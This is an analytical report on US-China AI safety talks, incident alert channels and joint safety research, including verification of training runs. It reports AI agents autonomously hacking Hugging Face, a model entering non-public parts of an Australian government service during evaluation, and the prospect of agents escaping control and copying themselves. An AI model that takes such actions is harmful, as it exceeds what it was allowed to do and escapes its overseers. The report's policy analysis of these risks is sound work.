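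Foreign governments had also complained that they did not know whom to contact in China about AI safety. Britain and the United States had set up government institutes to test models, but China had nothing similar. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the Chinese counterpart of those institutes. Fu Ying and Yao, both veterans of the expert dialogues, helped build it.

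The association is a network of existing bodies and has no power to inspect a company's model. This makes it useful for exchanging research but less useful in an emergency, when US officials would need to reach someone who can give orders.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The first session took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one.

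The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI regulation. Washington had announced before the talks that it would not negotiate over its export controls, the subject that mattered most to Beijing.

In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, agreed that there should be a second session, but it had not happened when Biden left office in January 2025. The approaching American election gave Beijing a reason to wait for the next president. The choice of delegates may also have mattered, since a diplomat responsible for China's relations with the United States as a whole could repeat China's position on chips but was less able to discuss how to test an AI model.

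Biden and Xi still reached one agreement at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. China had not, and two months before the Lima meeting it had declined to endorse a document on military AI from a conference in Seoul that included the same principle.

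The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could comply with it while using AI to interpret radar data or recommend targets. An officer with five minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an incoming attack is formally in control but may have little basis for disagreeing with the system. The statement also provides no way to verify compliance, and neither side would let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

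The agreement was still a real change in China's public position, and it required no concession from the United States. The Brookings and Tsinghua group had discussed the subject for years, but officials had good reasons of their own to agree, because neither government would gain from letting a machine make such a decision.

### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formally set one up, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks on the American side, still said the biggest AI risk to the United States was China getting ahead, according to Seth (2026) in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

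That July, about 700 OpenAI agents, working autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. The attack was close to the kind described in the Beijing red lines, and it strengthened calls for common safety standards. The case for cooperation weakened on 8 September, when the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. The Chinese government called the charge groundless.

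A week later Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's chief economic negotiator, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent then announced that the dialogue existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the talks had excluded chip controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

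Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two sides to reach a shared understanding of the main risks. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) lists his examples: agents that escape control, and terrorists, criminals or other non-state actors. He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they chose. China officially described the New York talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presented them as part of consultations on trade and the economy.

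The diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva had discussed only AI. Bessent and He Lifeng were senior enough to make commitments and met often, but they were also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths. That made it easier for either government to trade progress on AI safety for something else.

### The American and Chinese texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

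| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
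| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both kept "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who read the American text in that sense might conclude that the channel excludes accidents with ordinary models. The governments probably mean the same thing, but experts compiled the Brookings and Tsinghua glossary to prevent this kind of confusion.

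Otherwise the texts match closely, partly because they contain so few commitments. Neither defines an incident or mentions joint research. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The AI channel was therefore part of a wider attempt to keep disputes from escalating.

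Bessent later described a fuller agenda. He said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he also expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed none of these subjects, so they were topics the American side hoped to discuss, not an agreed programme.

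### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" on AI safety and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

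On 20 November Bessent announced a more definite result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in the military use of AI. His description of the agreement varied within the interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

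These are very different commitments. Some warships can already fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version would seem to forbid that, while the second would probably allow it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI. The Lima statement was narrower but firmer, because both governments published it in the same words.

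It is unclear whether officials also held the dialogue session promised for November. Bessent had said in September that they would meet in Shenzhen in about two months, but EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a separate date. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the session. Xinhua's report on the summit does not mention a session or the incident channel, and in AsiaOne's report Bessent does not say that the channel was working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

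### What an incident channel must specify

A channel for AI incidents needs rules on when to send an alert, who sends and receives it, and what both sides do next. EconoTimes found none of these rules in the public statements. It cites an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

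The Cold War offers a model. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Officials therefore knew which incidents to report and what to do about them. The two governments already had a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators tested every hour, and in 1987 they agreed to open centres staffed day and night.

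Setting a threshold for alerts is much harder for AI, because AI agents make small errors all the time, while a nuclear detonation is unmistakable. If the threshold is low, officials will receive so many alerts that they stop reading them carefully, but if it is high, the first alert may arrive after the damage is done.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had seen any individual's records. If the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from an American address and could easily take it for espionage. An agreement that required alerts only for incidents that caused harm might not cover such a case, because nobody would seem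 to have lost anything. Requiring an alert whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a foreign government's computers would cover it, and seems better suited to preventing a misunderstanding.

Bessent's descriptions leave the threshold unclear. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The difference matters for open-weight models. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack American hospitals, the attack might meet the first description, and also the second because the model is Chinese. But Beijing would have no way of knowing about the attack and so could not send a warning.

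Staffing depends on who learns of an incident first, usually a company. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, considered the lack of private-sector involvement an important gap. A warning might have to pass from an engineer in San Francisco to a company lawyer, an American agency, a duty officer in Beijing and finally a Chinese network operator. Agents that copy themselves between computers could spread far in that time. Each government would need rules on how quickly companies must report incidents to it, and duty officers who understand the technology and have permission to wake a minister.

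If one government warned the other that an AI model had escaped, the receiving government should at least acknowledge the message and say whom to contact. The sending government could identify the model and say when it escaped, which computers it had reached and the best known way to stop it, but some of those details would help the other country's hackers. The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since a state that had launched a cyberattack could falsely blame an escaped model. Records of the model's actions could support an honest account, but they might reveal how the model works.

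The two governments could avoid part of this problem by agreeing in advance on a short standard message that contains no technical secrets. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggested that the dialogue as a whole begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes.

### Whether the talks are worth having

Past incidents support sceptics in Washington who doubt that Beijing would answer a call. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Something similar happened in 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but the Chinese defence minister refused a call from the Pentagon after an American jet shot down a Chinese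 balloon in February 2023. His ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

That last case suggests that the silence was deliberate. American officers tend to see a hotline as a safety device, needed most when relations are worst, but Chinese leaders have often withdrawn contact in protest. They suspended several military channels after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. They could suspend an AI channel for similar reasons.

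Another objection is that Beijing uses talks to win concessions or to delay American controls. The Chinese delegation raised technology restrictions at Geneva. In November 2025, Washington suspended its rule on companies owned by Entity List members as part of a trade truce, so it has been willing to hold back controls to improve relations. But that truce was mainly about tariffs and rare earths. Beijing has gained little from any such strategy in the AI talks. Chips stayed off the agenda in New York, and the Commerce Department tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

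Chinese sceptics, for their part, complain that Americans talk about safety while trying to keep China behind. Bessent lent this complaint some support when he said after Shenzhen that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China sees this zero-sum attitude as the main obstacle, though he still expected the two countries to work together on some common interests.

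Supporters reply that these talks do not depend on trust. Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires only that both sides recognise shared vulnerabilities. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. This seems right, since people who have met and agreed on a vocabulary are more likely to understand each other's hurried messages.

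Talks can also help each side learn about the other, even when they produce no agreement. Siegfried Hecker, for example, learned how lax security was at a Chinese nuclear institute when he visited it in 1994. American officials could similarly learn from an AI dialogue which Chinese body can order a company to shut down a model, and whether that body's staff understand the risk of losing control of AI. Chinese officials could learn the same about Washington. Each side would have to consider that the other might be trying to mislead it.

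The information these talks provide has been worth having because the talks have had few drawbacks so far. The drawbacks would grow if Washington postponed justified controls to keep the talks going, or if officials relied on a channel that nobody would answer. Officials can reduce the risk of an unanswered channel by testing it regularly, including at night and during political disputes, and recording how long each side takes to reply.

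## Which AI safety research the two countries could share

While officials have discussed warnings and principles, researchers in the two countries have already done some AI safety work together. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and then stayed first. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The data come from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, and stop in 2022 because later figures were incomplete.

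Newer counts cover each country's output but not its joint papers. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 English-language articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, 6,772 with a Chinese author and 2,471 with a British one. Chinese output grew by 365 percent over the period and American output by 66 percent. As in AI research generally, China's first place may be due in large part to how much it publishes.

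China ranks lower among American partners in research on bias in AI, a small part of the field. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of that research, found 29 papers written jointly by American and British researchers, 17 by Americans and Canadians, 14 by Americans and Germans, and 13 by Americans and Chinese. About 22 percent of the Chinese papers had an American co-author, compared with 37 percent of the British ones.

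All the ETO figures depend on a very broad definition of safety, which a machine learning model applied to millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* warns that the results are estimates. The previous edition put American authors' share of safety articles at 30 percent, and the newer one puts it at 21 percent. The drop is so large that it probably reflects a change in how ETO identifies articles or authors. Some of the joint papers may have little to do with the extreme risks that the expert dialogues discuss.

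Yaqi Li argues in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that joint research on AI governance "intensified" while official cooperation broke down. Li's examples include the Brookings and Tsinghua glossary and the Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. These are mostly agreements on terms and priorities, so they are coordination rather than collaboration. Li's closest example of collaboration is a pair of reports that the Carnegie Endowment produced with Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, though neither involved laboratory experiments.

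### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues suggest judging any joint safety project by four risks:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. To study how a model might attack a power grid, for example, researchers need to know where the grid is weak.
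- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor, or secret way in, in shared software.

They then rated four kinds of research for which people had already proposed international cooperation.

| Research | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
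| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

These ratings are expert judgements, and none of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution. The ratings cover only risks, so a low score does not mean a project is worth doing. The four categories leave out much safety research, such as work on how a model reaches its answers.

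Verification means checking a claim someone has made. An inspector might receive a model and a list of its training data, and have to check whether the list is accurate. Verification research is a good candidate for sharing because confirming a fact about a model does not improve the model, and the two sides can agree beforehand which facts to check. Members of the Open Skies Treaty similarly let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

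The two countries also have good reason to develop verification tools jointly, since neither government is likely to trust a tool that the other built alone. But using the tools could reveal more than intended, because an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees how the owners protect it. Chinese officials may worry about this more than the ratings suggest. In the 1990s a Chinese institute refused to exchange seismic data on mining blasts because it feared revealing the size of past nuclear tests.

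Protocols are written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or the steps for deciding whether a model is safe to release. They have the lowest risk because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Work on them may produce little new science for the same reason, but it could still be very useful, because the incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up needs a common definition of an incident. The two countries could also compare their companies' safety commitments. Several American developers publish safety frameworks, and in 2024 a first group of 17 companies signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a Chinese government think tank. One danger is that governments and companies use standards to favour their own technology, although Bucknall and colleagues consider Chinese abuse of the process the exception.

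Shared infrastructure could range from software to computing clusters, and the risks vary widely. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes Inspect, a software package for testing models, and sharing a tool like that reveals little. Sharing a cluster is riskier because the chips that run a safety experiment can also train a model to carry out cyberattacks, although partners would have a better chance of noticing such misuse on a shared machine. A large cluster might also need an American licence under the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

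Among evaluations, tests of weapons-related knowledge cause the most concern. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers need to know which steps are difficult, and their questions and marking guide could reveal this to a partner. They also need techniques for getting the model to perform at its best, which would be just as useful to someone who wanted the pathogen. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. Even a simple score could help a weapons programme measure its progress. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk, and they benefit from people who know both languages and cultures.

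### Checking a training run

An American and a Chinese university could develop a way to check how much computing a company used to train a model. Both governments have written rules with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a check that both trusted would be useful. The company could save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training for each one, and see whether the results matched the saved copies.

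If the company had falsified a fraction f of the intervals and the inspector repeated k of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval would be about

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If there were 1,000 intervals and 5 percent were false, the inspector would have about a 92 percent chance of catching the company by repeating 50 intervals, which would take a twentieth of the original computing.

The project would do little to advance capabilities, because repeating old training does not produce a better model. It could help one side more than the other if the team practised on a leading company's model, since the saved copies and data records would show how to make it. The team could avoid this by training a small model on public text.

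Inspectors who used the method on a real company would need its data and parameters to repeat the training, and these are sensitive. The researchers would therefore have to design a check that runs on a machine in the company's building and releases only the result.

A dishonest partner's best opportunity to cheat would be in the software that checks training runs. Runs on different chips rarely match exactly, so the software has to allow small differences, and someone could set the allowance so that a particular kind of forgery passed. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find faults, which would make such tampering harder to hide.

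These precautions would be much less effective for a joint test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, because the test itself contains the sensitive knowledge. But the training check also has a serious limit, because it covers only the runs that a company declares. To find undeclared runs, inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of where advanced chips are and how they are being used.

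### Topics proposed for dialogue

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find subjects that already concerned both countries. Agreement was strongest on making AI reliable, telling users how a system works, using AI to improve safety, and bringing companies, academics and officials together. It was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities and most kinds of testing, and there was little on privacy or legal liability.

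In some areas of moderate agreement, the two countries took different approaches. One Chinese benchmark tested models on hazardous chemicals, but as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The American documents focused more on whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search would. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft.

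The comparison is also rather old. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American evidence came from an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked. They recommend four kinds of talks:

- governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced models from criminals and terrorists;
- standards bodies would work on the reliability of commercial products;
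- companies would agree on ways to label AI-generated content;
- Track II groups would compare newer ideas, such as using AI to evaluate other AI.

The first recommendation seems to conflict with the low ratings Bucknall and colleagues gave to work on weapons-related tests, although Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers. The two positions are compatible if the governments agree on what to test for and which results should cause alarm, but each writes and runs its own tests.

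Several later proposals are more modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that the two governments exchange technical best practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating an agreement. The exchange would not cover export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a standing dialogue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Participants would agree on definitions, share information about risks, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards.

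In September 2026, members of a US-China expert dialogue warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The US government has suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

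Most of these ideas are for coordination and would count as protocols in Bucknall and colleagues' scheme. They are the easiest to agree on, but they would not create working relationships like those formed at Daya Bay or Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Chinese preferences are harder to establish. According to an analysis from Tsinghua CISS, the centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, Beijing has called for serious technical engagement but has not published a clear agenda. The Americans have therefore proposed many of the topics.

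### Weapon locks and a joint nuclear test

The United States and the Soviet Union shared some safety technology during the Cold War. In the early 1960s, for example, the Americans shared with the Soviets the basic idea of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything important about the weapons.

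Americans would be safer if Soviet engineers used the locks and would have lost very little otherwise, so American officials did not need to know whether the engineers would use them. The same reasoning applies to some AI safety methods. An American laboratory that found a reliable way to stop models from copying themselves would benefit if Chinese developers adopted it. The laboratory could publish the method without any agreement or joint project.

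The comparison with locks on nuclear weapons works less well for safety methods that also improve the product. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful as well as safer, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. If a method is deeply embedded in how a company trains its models, the company may also be unable to explain it without revealing the training process. Even for nuclear weapons, American officials were less willing to share safety knowledge with China, and they kept weapons safety out of the laboratory exchange of the 1990s.

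The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 involved much closer collaboration, between the United States and the Soviet Union. A 1974 treaty had limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the two countries disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Distant seismometers gave uncertain results because rock carries shock waves differently at different test sites. Each country therefore let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions, in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan the following month.

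The American method used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and electrical pulses showed how quickly the cable shortened. Scientists could calculate the size of the explosion from that rate. The American and Soviet governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect that December.

The scientists in 1988 had a definite limit to check and an explosion they could measure. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit for AI, and a training run inside a data centre is much easier to hide than an explosion. Private companies also own most of the relevant machines and knowledge. The balance of power is different too. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* argues that the better parallel for AI is China's nuclear build-up, in which China seems to be racing for parity instead of negotiating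 while it is behind.

If that is right, Beijing will probably refuse limits on its models while it is short of advanced chips. But it could take part in research on verification, which commits no one to a limit. The Americans and Soviets tested their measuring methods two years before they agreed on the final rules, and without that work they might not have agreed.

### What the law allows

American law has no general ban on joint AI safety research with China. What a university can do depends mainly on who funds the research, who the partner is, and whether the team intends to publish.

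| Who pays the American researchers | Chinese partner | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| A private donor or company | On no American list | Publish joint work without an export licence; unpublished private technology may need one |
| A private donor or company | On the Entity List, such as Beihang University | Write open papers together; the Americans need a licence to send equipment or private technology |
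| The Pentagon | On the Pentagon's list, such as Fudan University | No joint fundamental research |
| The National Science Foundation | At an institution that the foundation restricts | No joint project |
| Anyone | On the SDN list | Generally nothing |

Scientists with federal grants can often still work with an unlisted university if they declare the connection, though some agencies, including NASA and NIH, have extra rules. Government laboratories have less freedom. The renewed Science and Technology Agreement excludes AI, so official institutes would need a separate arrangement to run a joint test. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, but the American institute has no comparable programme with China.

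Companies can also use the fundamental research exclusion, but their most useful contribution to a safety project would be their unreleased models, which they do not intend to publish. No American export rule now applies specifically to model parameters, although general limits on listed and military recipients still do.

A responsible team studying dangerous capabilities might want to publish its general findings but withhold the prompts that made a model give dangerous answers. The exclusion would not cover those prompts, so sharing them with the Chinese partner might require a licence. The law therefore makes it easiest to work together on safety research that the team can publish in full, which Bucknall and colleagues also consider the least risky.

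University checks do not always reflect these differences. Researchers usually have to look into a partner's military ties, search sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, according to Bucknall and colleagues. They found few tools designed for the risks of a particular technology. An administrator could therefore treat a joint study of biased answers much like a joint study of hacking with the same partner.

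The Chinese partner must also follow Chinese law, and under the draft controls of October 2026 Beijing could block a joint test of models' ability to hack even if Washington allowed it. The project on checking training runs would face fewer obstacles. An American university with private money and an unlisted Chinese partner could probably start it now if they used a small model and published the code. The university would still have to weigh the project's value against the attention it might attract from Congress.

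### Capability gains and unverifiable use

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. This reduced harmful answers, but it also helped turn models that only continued a piece of text into useful assistants. If Chinese and American partners developed another such method together, both would gain more capable AI as well as safer AI.

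This is a good reason to be selective, but a weaker argument against work on incident definitions or training checks, which would hardly improve a model. Chinese laboratories also gain less from collaborating on published research, since they can read the results anyway. Without collaboration they would miss only the practical experience of doing the work, which is what the House Select Committee worries about them gaining. If a method would make dangerous systems much more powerful, keeping Chinese scientists off the project would not solve the problem. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it may be better not to do such research at all.

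Neither country can check how the other uses what it learns. The example of the weapon locks suggests a way to decide when this matters. American officials could ask whether sharing a method would still leave the United States better off if China ignored it or put it to the worst likely use. A way of stopping models from copying themselves might pass that test, but a method that makes AI agents follow orders more reliably might fail it, because the Chinese armed forces could use it to build better weapons.

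The problem is more serious when one government makes a concession in return for the other's promise. If Washington delayed an American model because Beijing had promised to follow the same safety protocol, it would need evidence that Chinese companies were keeping the promise. The training check could provide some of that evidence for declared training runs, but none for secret ones. That is a reason to start work on verification before either government has to rely on it.
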